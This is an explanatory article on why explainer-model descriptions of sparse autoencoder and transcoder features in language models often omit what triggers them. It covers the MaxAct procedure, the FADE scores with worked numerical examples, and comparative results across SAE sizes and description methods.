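# Why descriptions of sparse features often fail to say what triggers them

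## How does a sparse feature get its description?

A sparse feature is a unit that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity so that people can read part of what the model computes. It is zero on most of a text and positive in a few places. One model can yield millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so a second language model, the explainer model, usually writes a short description of each feature from passages where it is active. The literature also calls these descriptions "labels", "explanations" or "interpretations". Many of them name a related topic but omit the feature's trigger, the property of the input that makes it activate. Why this happens depends on what goes into a feature's value and what the explainer model is given.

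### Features inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that each later layer adds to. An attention head adds information from earlier tokens, using weights that set how much each of them counts. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It computes the values of several thousand units, called neurons, and adds a combination of them to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

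By the middle of the model, the vector at a token represents more than that token. The vector at "bank" may also contain the information that "river" came earlier in the sentence, because an attention head has moved it there. Anything computed from the vector at "bank" can therefore depend on "river" too.

Interpretability researchers first tried to read individual neurons. Most neurons turned out to be polysemantic, which is to say that they activate on several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE first encodes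 the stream vector **x** into feature activations and then decodes these into an approximation of **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is its encoder vector and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder vector, while $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are constants that the SAE learns. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is why a feature can be exactly zero. (Some other SAEs keep only the *k* largest activations instead.) Training minimises

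$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and the number λ sets how strongly. Without the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the second term, the SAE could escape the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long.

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so even perfect descriptions of its features would have covered only part of what those activations contained.

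A feature activates when the dot product of **x** with its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is large enough to bring the sum above zero. The decoder vector determines what an active feature writes, and passing it through the unembedding shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. These tokens need not have any recognisable connection to the inputs that activate the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. They found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. "Reputation" is a fair summary of what the feature writes, but it is little help in finding text that activates it.

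A transcoder has the same two steps and a different target. An SAE takes in a vector and rebuilds that same vector. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer takes in, and researchers train it to reproduce what the layer puts out:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A transcoder's encoder vectors read the stream before the layer, and its decoder vectors write what the layer would have added. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets researchers split one feature's influence on a later one into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on the weights. When writing descriptions, though, people have mostly treated transcoder features just like SAE features.

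### The standard procedure

The usual method of describing sparse features predates their use in language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed it at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) summarize the steps in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They sent these top-activating examples to GPT-4, with each token next to its activation value, and GPT-4 returned a short description.

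OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. The score measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from the description alone, and a little over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that the method describes a correlation without trying to explain its mechanism, so even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text. The team already knew that descriptions could be too broad, a problem that the paper's credits say Leo Gao was the first of them to notice.

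Researchers applied the procedure to SAEs within the same year, with little change. Paulo and colleagues built an open version for use on millions of features, which is a good guide to current practice.

1. They ran a sample of 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and stored the feature activations.
2. For each feature they chose 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, on which the feature was active. They drew from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas many others take only the strongest passages.
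3. They marked the active tokens with double angle brackets and gave the strength of each in parentheses after the passage.
4. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for a concise description of what the marked passages had in common.

At their prices this came to about $200 per million features, which explains a good deal of the method's popularity.

Two common ways to show an explainer model where a feature is active are delimiters around the active tokens and lists of token–value pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the original lists with several simpler layouts. The lists used 2,338 tokens per neuron, while text with brackets around the active words used 886. The simpler layouts also produced better descriptions when GPT-3.5 was the explainer model, but the differences mostly vanished with GPT-4. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested both numbers and delimiters on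 SAE features and found a slight advantage for numbers, and only modest gains from showing 50 passages instead of 15. Layout seems to matter little once the explainer model is capable.

Puri and colleagues call the general method MaxAct, for "maximum activation", and their own variant MaxAct*. They split about 6 GB of text from the Pile, a public training corpus, into 88.7 million single sentences. For each feature, they ranked the sentences by their highest activation, kept the top 1,000 (roughly the strongest 0.001%), and drew 15 of those at random so that a few unusual sentences at the very top would not determine the description. They then prompted an explainer model to name the concept common to the highlighted tokens, ignoring the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. They did specify that only words before a highlighted token can have affected that token, and that the model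 could answer that there was no concept.

Most people who read feature descriptions find them on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many open SAEs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces one such page, which shows passages with the active tokens highlighted, a histogram of activation strengths, and the words that the feature promotes and suppresses most. Visitors can check a description against this evidence, at least when they look at one feature at a time. Paulo and colleagues released their descriptions for several SAEs together with Neuronpedia. The site also hosts MaxAct descriptions for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, which Puri and colleagues used as a baseline for MaxAct*. MaxAct* did better on three of the four FADE scores, which measure how well a description fits its feature, and tied on the fourth. But Puri and colleagues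 had used FADE to tune the MaxAct* prompt, so some advantage was to be expected.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEVerbalizer* that work on describing SAE features still relies mainly on observation from outside. They propose training a model to put decoder vectors into words directly.

### A small example

Suppose that a feature activates on the word "minutes", but only in a sentence that opens with a command. (The feature is invented.) A corpus with many recipes in it might supply these top-activating examples, with the active token marked:

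- Simmer the lentils for twenty «minutes», then add the spinach.
- Bake the loaf for forty «minutes» or until the crust is dark.
- Rest the dough for ten «minutes» before you roll it out.

An explainer model might well return "cooking times in recipes", which is true of all three passages and which most readers would accept. But the feature stays at zero on a new sentence written to fit that description, "The lentils took twenty minutes to soften", because the sentence is not a command. The feature does activate on "Restart the router and wait ten minutes", which has nothing to do with food.

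The explainer model's description was reasonable given the three passages. They fit both a cooking time and a length of time inside an instruction, and the first reading is more natural. The marks don't help to separate the two, because they fall on "minutes", where the feature activates, while "Simmer", "Bake" and "Rest" would each have the value zero in a list of token–value pairs. The information that the sentence is a command reached "minutes" through attention, which the explainer model has no access to. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note more generally that activation values do not always show which tokens caused a feature to activate.

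Some features are easy for this procedure to describe because the marked words are also what triggers them. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the passages that activate it most strongly do mention the bridge.

### What people use descriptions for

Researchers use descriptions mainly as an index of features. Someone who wants to know whether a model has features for deception, or for security holes in code, will search the descriptions before looking at any activations. Others use descriptions to pick features for steering, which means changing a feature's value to alter what the model writes. Descriptions can also suggest hypotheses about a body of text, as when a feature described as mentioning food-safety issues turns out to predict low restaurant ratings.

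Schools, journals and employers act on the verdicts of AI-text detectors that nobody can inspect. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, a simple classifier over SAE features. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, describes each feature in at most 20 words, and the team drops every feature whose description predicts its activations too poorly. An auditor who questions a verdict gets a list of the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. On academic peer reviews, one feature that counts towards machine authorship has the description "the word 'thorough'".

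The auditor thus relies on the description to learn what the detector reacts to. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in this, using the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the description will probably mention just "Tom" and still get a perfect score on that corpus. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the real activations. About half of the descriptions were practically perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Such a check suits features for words and punctuation, which are presumably easier to describe, so the share of near-perfect descriptions could be lower for abstract features.

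In their other experiments, which were more encouraging, they had a model rewrite documents to remove whatever a description named, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance. The two agreed well on peer reviews (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81) and less well on more varied text (0.36 to 0.62). But removal is a lenient test. If a feature responds only to "Tom" after "Hello" but is described as responding to "Tom", a rewrite that deletes every "Tom" reduces the feature to zero, just as a rewrite based on the exact description would.

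To judge whether the detector penalizes a writer for a harmless habit of style, an auditor has to know which uses of a word activate the feature. The description "Tom" would lead the auditor to think that all uses of the word do.

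## When does a description say what triggers a feature?

A description gives a feature's trigger if someone who knows only the description can write new text that activates the feature. The writer must not see the passages the description was based on, because copying one would activate the feature even if the description were poor. Dugan and colleagues' feature, for example, activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". The description "'Tom' after 'Hello'" meets the standard, but "'Tom'" does not, because most sentences about somebody called Tom don't activate the feature.

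A single new text that activates the feature is weak evidence for the description, because a person who writes fifty sentences about Tom may well begin one of them with "Hello Tom". How well the description says what triggers the feature depends on how many of the new texts activate it, and on whether they do so at a higher rate than ordinary text, which activates some features quite often.

### Sufficiency and coverage

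By this standard, any text that fits the description must activate the feature, but the description need not cover everything that activates it. For example, if a feature activates on the name of any day of the week, every text written from the description "Wednesday" will activate it, even though the description leaves out the other six days.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ask for both. They read a description *E* as the claim that a neuron activates on all the texts that fit *E* and on no others:

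$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

Here $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on a text $q$, and $[\![E]\!]$ is the set of texts that fit the description $E$. The claim can fail in two ways. A Type I error is a text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, which happens when the description leaves out a condition that the trigger requires. When the description is too narrow, some texts activate the neuron without fitting the description, and these are Type II errors.

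One of their neurons shows both. GPT-4 had described it as responding to the word "most" and words related to comparison. It activated on a sentence about "a singular event for most people" but not on "She is the most talented artist in the group", which contains "most" and is a comparison. It also activated on a sentence about two parties' hostility towards each other, which the description does not cover.

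Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all from the small group that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. On average, 64% of the texts that fit the description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the texts that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). FADE swaps the two terms because it treats the feature's activation as the prediction and the description as the ground truth.

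A score that checks for only one of these kinds of error can miss the other completely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on common scores, using missing or superfluous concept labels. In six settings, recall never fell when labels were superfluous, and precision fell less than half the time when labels were missing.

### What FADE assumes

Of the four scores in FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation), only Clarity closely follows the standard above. FADE requires the model that contains the feature, a large collection of natural text, and an evaluating model that writes test texts and judges whether a text fits the description. In most of their experiments, Puri and colleagues used 5.4 million sentences from the test portion of the Pile as the natural text and GPT-4o mini as the evaluating model.

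They make four assumptions, which they concede will not always hold:

1. **Binary concept expression.** A text either expresses the described concept or does not.
2. **Concept sparsity.** The concept is rare in natural text, although a large enough collection contains some examples.
3. **Feature reactivity.** The feature activates significantly more strongly on texts that express the concept. It may respond to several unrelated things, provided that the description names them all.
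4. **Causality.** Changing the feature's value changes, in a predictable way, how much concept-related text the model writes.

Puri and colleagues assume binary expression and reactivity, which lets them treat a feature as a classifier for its own description. A high activation counts as a prediction that the described concept is present, so standard classifier metrics apply.

### Clarity

To measure Clarity, Puri and colleagues ask the evaluating model 15 times for texts that express the description, and remove duplicates. They request variety in style, tone, context and length. They compare these texts with the natural sentences, without filtering out any that happen to fit the description. Others have asked a model to write comparison texts without the concept, but Puri and colleagues expected that telling it to avoid a subject would distort the writing.

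Let $A_c$ be the feature's activations on the test texts and $A_n$ its activations on the natural sentences. The score is the absolute Gini coefficient:

$$G_{abs} = \left|\,2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n} \mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

To compute the score, every test text is paired with every natural sentence. The score is twice the share of pairs in which the test text has the higher activation, minus one, with any minus sign dropped. It is 1 if the test text has the higher activation in every pair, and 0 if it does in half of them, as would happen by chance.

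Suppose a feature activates on the expression "having something under one's belt". (The numbers here are invented.) Its activations on five natural sentences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. On four texts written from the description "belt", they are 0, 0, 0 and 3, because three texts are about trousers and one happens to use the expression. Comparing each text with each sentence gives 20 pairs. The text with activation 3 has a higher activation than all five sentences. Each of the other three texts ties with four sentences and is lower than the fifth, which makes 12 ties. If each pair where the text is higher counts as 1 and each tie as half, the total is 5 + 6 = 11 out of 20, or 0.55, and Clarity is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. Four texts written from the full expression have activations 2, 3, 4 and 5. They are higher in all 20 pairs, so Clarity is 1.0.

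Counting a tie as half a win departs from the printed formula, which counts only strict wins. Under the printed formula, "belt" would win 5 of 20 pairs and score |0.5 − 1| = 0.50. Worse, if the feature stayed at zero on all of a description's test texts and all the natural sentences, the description would win no pairs and score |0 − 1| = 1, the best possible score. This could easily happen with features that are zero on most text, and Puri and colleagues are very unlikely to have intended it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, whose paper shares five authors with FADE, state that Clarity is 0 when the two sets of activations are indistinguishable, which is the result when ties count as half.

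They also give the score a simple meaning. Suppose that a share *s* of the test texts activates the feature, each more strongly than any natural sentence, and that a share *p* of the natural sentences activates it at all. Before the minus sign is dropped, the score works out as

$$s - p\,(1 - s)$$

For "belt" this is 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.10. When a feature is active on very few sentences, *p* is close to zero, so Clarity is roughly the share of test texts that activate the feature. Generative accuracy, a score from other work, measures this share directly.

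Dropping the minus sign makes sense for neurons, some of which go negative when a concept is present. For sparse features, however, it can raise the score when fewer texts activate the feature. If none of the four "belt" texts had activated the feature, the result would have been −0.2 and the Clarity 0.2, which is better than the 0.10 for one success out of four. A score produced this way can never exceed *p*, so the effect matters little for a feature that is rarely active.

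### Responsiveness, Purity and Faithfulness

Responsiveness and Purity use natural text only. Puri and colleagues draw 500 sentences for each feature, 50 from those with the strongest activations and 450 spread equally over four lower bands of activation strength, so that sentences that activate the feature weakly or not at all are well represented. The evaluating model rates each sentence 0 if it does not express the concept, 1 if it expresses it vaguely or partially, and 2 if it expresses it clearly. Sentences rated 1 are excluded. Responsiveness is again the absolute Gini coefficient, here comparing the activations of sentences rated 2 with those of sentences rated 0.

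Purity is the average precision of the same ratings:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

A threshold moves down the list of sentences from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each position *j*, the precision $p_j$ is the share of sentences above the threshold that fit the description, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all fitting sentences that are above it. Purity is high when the fitting sentences come before all the others.

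Roughly, Clarity tests whether fitting the description is enough to activate the feature, and Purity tests whether text that activates the feature fits the description. Both are needed, as shown by a feature that responds to any day of the week but is described as "Wednesday". Texts written from that description all activate the feature, so Clarity is close to 1. Suppose that 50 of 500 sentences activate the feature equally, 7 of them mentioning Wednesday and 43 mentioning other days. The remaining 450 mention no day and leave the feature at zero. Responsiveness is still about 0.91, because the 7 Wednesday sentences activate the feature more strongly than the 450 and tie with the other 43. Purity is 7/50, or 0.14, and is the only one of the three measures to show that the description is too narrow.

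Puri and colleagues found a real case in a neuron of Llama 3.1 8B. The research lab Transluce had described it as activating on names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna". It does activate on such names, and the description scored well on Clarity and Responsiveness. But the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in code, and the description's Purity score was near zero.

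Faithfulness concerns what the feature writes. For a sparse feature, Puri and colleagues take its highest activation in natural text, multiply it by factors from −50 to 50, and have the model continue 50 sampled texts by 30 tokens under each setting. The evaluating model judges how many continuations express the concept. With $R_0$ as that proportion when the feature is set to zero, and max(**R**) as the proportion under the most effective factor,

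$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10% of continuations express the concept with the feature at zero and 55% do under the best factor, Faithfulness is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. A high value is no evidence about what triggers the feature. The description "reputation" might well score high for the Gemma 2 9B feature that promotes such words. But it would probably never be tested for Faithfulness, because Puri and colleagues run that test only on descriptions that score at least 0.5 on both Clarity and Responsiveness.

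### Four features and the scores they fail

Puri and colleagues illustrate FADE with four features whose descriptions fall short in different ways.

| Feature | What is wrong | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Activates on the expression "under someone's belt"; the description is "belt" | Clarity |
| 1776 | Activates strongly on "each", but also on many unrelated general words | Clarity, Purity |
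| 7657 | The description captures the main concept of a polysemantic feature and omits the others | Purity |
| 10647 | The description is too broad | Responsiveness, Purity |

Feature 128 is the clearest case of a description that leaves out the trigger. Natural sentences that activate the feature contain the word "belt", so a rater who has only the description will say the sentences fit it. However, test texts about belts do not activate the feature.

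The description of feature 10647 is also too broad, but it scores low on different measures, probably because the things the descriptions name differ in how common they are. Suppose 50 sentences activate a feature equally, 450 leave it silent, and all 50 fit the description. If the description is "belt", the silent sentences will hardly ever mention one, and Responsiveness and Purity are both 1. If the description is so broad that 100 of the silent sentences also fit it, Responsiveness drops to 0.33 and Purity to 0.53. Purity therefore doesn't measure coverage alone, because it also falls when a description is broad enough to fit ordinary sentences. "Belt" is too broad, but a test on 450 ordinary sentences is unlikely to show it. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to SAE features in bulk and found a cluster with this same pattern of low Clarity and moderate to high Responsiveness and Purity.

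Feature 1776 illustrates why a low Clarity score may not mean that the description misses the trigger. If a feature responds to many general words, many natural sentences activate it, so texts containing "each" stand out less. The description is incomplete, but its test texts may still activate the feature.

### Limits of the test

FADE treats a concept as either present or absent, so it would discard sentences that only partly fit a description. In a comparison of evaluating models, GPT-4o rated natural sentences against Neuronpedia's descriptions and found 19,716 clear fits and 24,766 partial ones, so partial fits made up more than half of the sentences related to a description. They are also the hardest to judge. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o on only 45% of them, compared with 79% of the clear fits and 93% of the unrelated sentences. A sentence about a leather belt might well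 count as a partial fit for "having something under one's belt", and such near misses help show exactly which text triggers a feature and which doesn't.

Common concepts cause a different problem, because Clarity uses unfiltered natural text for comparison. Suppose a feature activates on commas, its description is "a comma", and 60% of natural sentences contain one. The test texts activate the feature more strongly than the 40% of sentences without a comma, but only as strongly as the other 60%, so a perfect description scores 0.4. A concept may also be missing from the natural text entirely. Puri and colleagues' preprocessing left no line breaks in their sentences, so they had no natural text for testing a feature that activates on new lines.

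Clarity also depends on the model that writes the test texts. FADE's prompt allows that model to leave the concept implicit, which suits a description like "irony" but not one like "the word 'each'", where the text must contain the word. The model may also write texts that don't fit the description, even when the description is exact. Huang and colleagues checked their GPT-3.5 sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes were on descriptions of spelling and similar properties, which are not directly available to a model whose input is whole tokens.

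The test writer's habits can also raise a description's score. The invented feature that activates on "minutes" in a command was described as "cooking times in recipes". A language model asked for texts about cooking times will probably write many instructions, such as "Simmer for ten minutes", and these activate the feature. If ten of fifteen texts were like this, the description would get a Clarity of around 0.67 even though it omits the trigger. Puri and colleagues note that a model may describe a feature for a concept in English without mentioning English, though it would name any other language. If the test writer also defaults to English, the omission does not lower the description's score.

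Even with an ideal writer, the cause of a low score remains unclear. Some features have low sensitivity, which means they often fail to activate on new text that closely resembles their own activating examples, and a better description may not help with those.

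## How often do descriptions leave the trigger out?

When a language model writes texts from a description of an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, roughly 40% to 70% of those texts fail to activate the feature on average. The figure depends on the description method and the number of features in the SAE. Puri and colleagues made the first of these measurements. They drew 1,000 random features from one layer at a time, mostly layer 20 of 26, and ran FADE with its usual settings, using sentences from the Pile as natural text and GPT-4o mini as the evaluating model.

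### Neurons and SAE features

Researchers built SAEs to separate what neurons mix together, which might make SAE features easier to describe. Puri and colleagues compared the two at layer 20, using MaxAct* descriptions for both. The SAE features scored higher on the measures that use natural text, with a Responsiveness of 0.78 against 0.74 for neurons and a Purity of 0.69 against 0.61. They scored lower on Clarity, at 0.57 against 0.67.

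For a rarely active feature, Clarity is roughly the share of test texts that activate it. About 71 of this SAE's roughly 16,000 features are active on an average token, and the Pile sentences average about 25 words, so an average feature is active on perhaps a tenth of the sentences. At that rate, a Clarity of 0.57 means a little over 60% of the test texts activated the feature.

The neurons' 0.67 can't be read the same way, because a neuron has some non-zero value on nearly every token. There are therefore hardly any ties, and any consistent difference between GPT-4o mini's texts and Pile sentences, such as their length, can move the score away from zero. This may explain part of the neurons' lead. Scoring each neuron with another neuron's description would show how much, since Clarity should be near zero if these differences have no effect.

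The finding that SAE features are harder to describe precisely than neurons also rests on a single layer, layer 20, which favoured the neurons. Their Clarity was 0.67 there, compared with 0.60 at layer 3, 0.44 at layer 12 and 0.59 at layer 25. The average across the four layers is about 0.58, almost the same as for the SAE features at layer 20. Layer 20 was also where Puri and colleagues had tuned the MaxAct* method. They inspected 50 random neurons from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic.

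### Descriptions that are close but too broad

A stronger reason to think that SAE features have a problem of their own is the way their scores are distributed. Puri and colleagues' plot of Clarity for SAE features has a peak at the low end, which they trace partly to the cluster of features that score low on Clarity alone, as "belt" does. They give three more examples, all with MaxAct* descriptions:

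- Feature 475 is described as the token "self", appearing often as a sign of object-oriented code.
- The description of feature 653 is "Word 'make' in different forms, expressions and concepts".
- Feature 821 supposedly activates on phrases that signal a list or an explanation.

Feature 475 has a Responsiveness of 0.93 and a Purity of 0.81, which would normally suggest a good description. But the feature stays at zero on some uses of "self" and activates on a few other tokens. GPT-4o mini will write code with "self" in it when asked for text that fits the description, but the description doesn't specify which uses activate the feature. Puri and colleagues think features 653 and 821 are similar. Each appears to respond to a particular token in a particular context, and the description omits the context.

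The high scores on natural text probably come from the sampling, as with "belt". The corpus must contain many sentences with the wrong kind of "self", but a sample of 500 would include few of them.

### Larger SAEs

Puri and colleagues compared two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. Clarity was lower for the larger SAE.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, found the same with other descriptions. This group, from MIT and Apple, shares no authors with FADE and sampled 100 features from every layer, so its result does not depend on layer 20. GPT-4o mini wrote three kinds of description: one from OpenAI's token–value lists, one from passages with brackets around the active tokens, and one in the group's own structured language. Descriptions in that language can specify an exact string, a word in all its forms,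 or a category such as "political title", and can restrict any of these to a context. The Clarity test was a smaller version of FADE's, with ten requests for test texts and an equal number of random passages for comparison.

| Descriptions | Measured by | Clarity, 16K | Clarity, 65K | Responsiveness, 16K | Responsiveness, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Puri and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
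| MaxAct* | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Token–value lists | Boggust and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Bracketed passages | Boggust and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Structured language | Boggust and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Clarity falls by 0.09 to 0.14 in every row, while Responsiveness falls by at most 0.07. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description is more likely to miss. But the number of features cannot be the only factor. Boggust and colleagues also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small with about 25,000 features, and all three kinds of description had higher Clarity on it (0.45, 0.70 and 0.68) than on the smaller Gemma SAE.

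Part of the fall for MaxAct* is an artefact of the corpus, which had no line breaks. The explainer model therefore had to describe line-break features from unrelated sentences. It described one such feature in the 65K SAE as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's description of the same feature, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong, even though its examples showed what activates the feature.

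Descriptions in the structured language scored about the same on Clarity as ordinary prose descriptions written from bracketed passages. If vague wording were the main problem, a language for specifying an exact string and its context should have helped more. The explainer model may often fail to identify the trigger, although the result could also be due to GPT-4o mini having to learn the language from a short prompt.

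### Descriptions written without a language model

Puri and colleagues included two cheap baselines that use no explainer model. TF-IDF, a standard method for finding distinctive words, selects words that are frequent in 15 of the feature's top-activating examples and rare elsewhere. The unembedding baseline lists the ten tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most. These are the results for the 16K SAE:

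| Descriptions | Clarity | Faithfulness | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct* | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Unembedding | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

On Clarity, then, the descriptions that people actually found on Neuronpedia were no better than a list of distinctive words.

The unembedding lists have the lowest Clarity because they contain no information about the feature's inputs. They still score a surprisingly high 0.38, presumably because many features promote words that also activate them, or similar words. Feature 1139, for example, promotes "troubles", "difficulties" and "problems", and text written from such a list is likely to mention trouble. But "into trouble" activates the feature most strongly. The MaxAct* description includes both words and has a higher Clarity.

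The same lists score highest on Faithfulness, which the test's design almost guarantees. Amplifying a feature adds its decoder vector to the stream, which makes the promoted tokens more likely, and the evaluating model then checks the output for the words on the list. The size of the lead is less certain, because descriptions with low Clarity or Responsiveness never reached the Faithfulness test, so the four averages may cover different features. Puri and colleagues also report the Faithfulness of MaxAct* as 0.17 in their comparison of SAE sizes but 0.21 here.

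### What the averages hide

The standard deviations that Boggust and colleagues report suggest that a mean Clarity of 0.45 comes from a mixture of good descriptions and useless ones, rather than from descriptions that each work about half the time. For bracketed passages on the 65K SAE, the standard deviation is 0.40. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, and the highest possible with a mean of 0.45, if every score were either 0 or 1, is 0.50.

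The two numbers also set a minimum for the share of very poor descriptions. Let $C$ be a feature's Clarity, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $q$ be the share of features with $C$ below 0.25. The product $(C - 0.25)(1 - C)$ is never negative when $C$ is between 0.25 and 1, and never less than −0.25 when $C$ is between 0 and 0.25. Its average is therefore at least $-0.25\,q$, which rearranges to

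$$q \ \ge\ 4\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1.25\,\mu + 0.25)$$

On the 65K SAE, this bound gives a minimum of 20% for bracketed passages and about 41% for token–value lists, where the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.32. On the 16K SAE, the minimums are 5% for passages and 22% for lists. The true shares are probably higher, because the bound is exact only if every score is 0, 0.25 or 1. Some of these low scores will be due to features with low sensitivity rather than descriptions that omit the trigger.

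Puri and colleagues warn that their results have high variance. This makes the score of a single description hard to predict, but it matters less for comparing averages, because with 1,000 features and a standard deviation near 0.4, the standard error of a mean is only about 0.013. The gap between MaxAct* and Neuronpedia is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Neuronpedia and TF-IDF could easily be.

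### Other evaluators and newer SAEs

Both groups used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the test texts. Boggust and colleagues repeated part of their study on 520 GPT-2 features with the larger GPT-4o as both explainer and evaluator. Clarity rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for token–value lists but barely changed for bracketed passages (0.71 to 0.73) or the structured language (0.69 to 0.68). When Puri and colleagues changed only the explainer model, their score rose by 0.03. These tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o mini alone explains the low scores, but GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might do better as explainer or evaluator.

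People also make mistakes when they write text from descriptions. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases based on descriptions that the researchers had already checked for accuracy. One feature activates on times followed by "p.m.", and its description mentioned hours in the "p.m." format. One participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

Transcoders appear to have the same problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 transcoder features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and found that descriptions based on top-activating examples tended to be too general, which lowered their Clarity. Neuronpedia's descriptions did worst on context-dependent features.

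It is harder to say whether the pattern holds for Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. Meng and colleagues worked with twelve of these SAEs, each with about 262,000 features, and write that Neuronpedia's descriptions of them vary substantially in reliability. They kept a description for their training data only if a language model judged that the feature's examples shared a coherent pattern and that the description was specific and consistent with them. They used larger training sets where enough descriptions qualified, but for the SAE halfway through each of their three models they report results only for the smallest size, 12,000 descriptions. This resembles the trouble Puri and colleagues had with the neurons in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, though the filter doesn't test Clarity. Meng and colleagues' main score doesn't test it either, because it measures how often their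 own descriptions agree with Neuronpedia's, and two descriptions that omit the same condition would count as agreeing.

To count omissions directly, someone has to decide what each feature's description leaves out. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for doing this at scale. Researchers compare several descriptions of a feature with its activating examples and assign the feature to a category. A classifier trained on their decisions then labels the rest. Two of the five categories are for descriptions that omit a shared pattern: "Missed Syntax" for surface patterns such as a common word ending, and "Missed Context" for topic, domain or tone. Three experts used the system on 16,384 SAE features. Researchers judge the descriptions against the pattern they can see in the examples, so the method depends on them noticing patterns that the explainer model's descriptions omit.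 Someone who agreed with the description that the "minutes" examples are about cooking times would label that feature "Well-Explained".

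## Why do the strongest examples hide the trigger?

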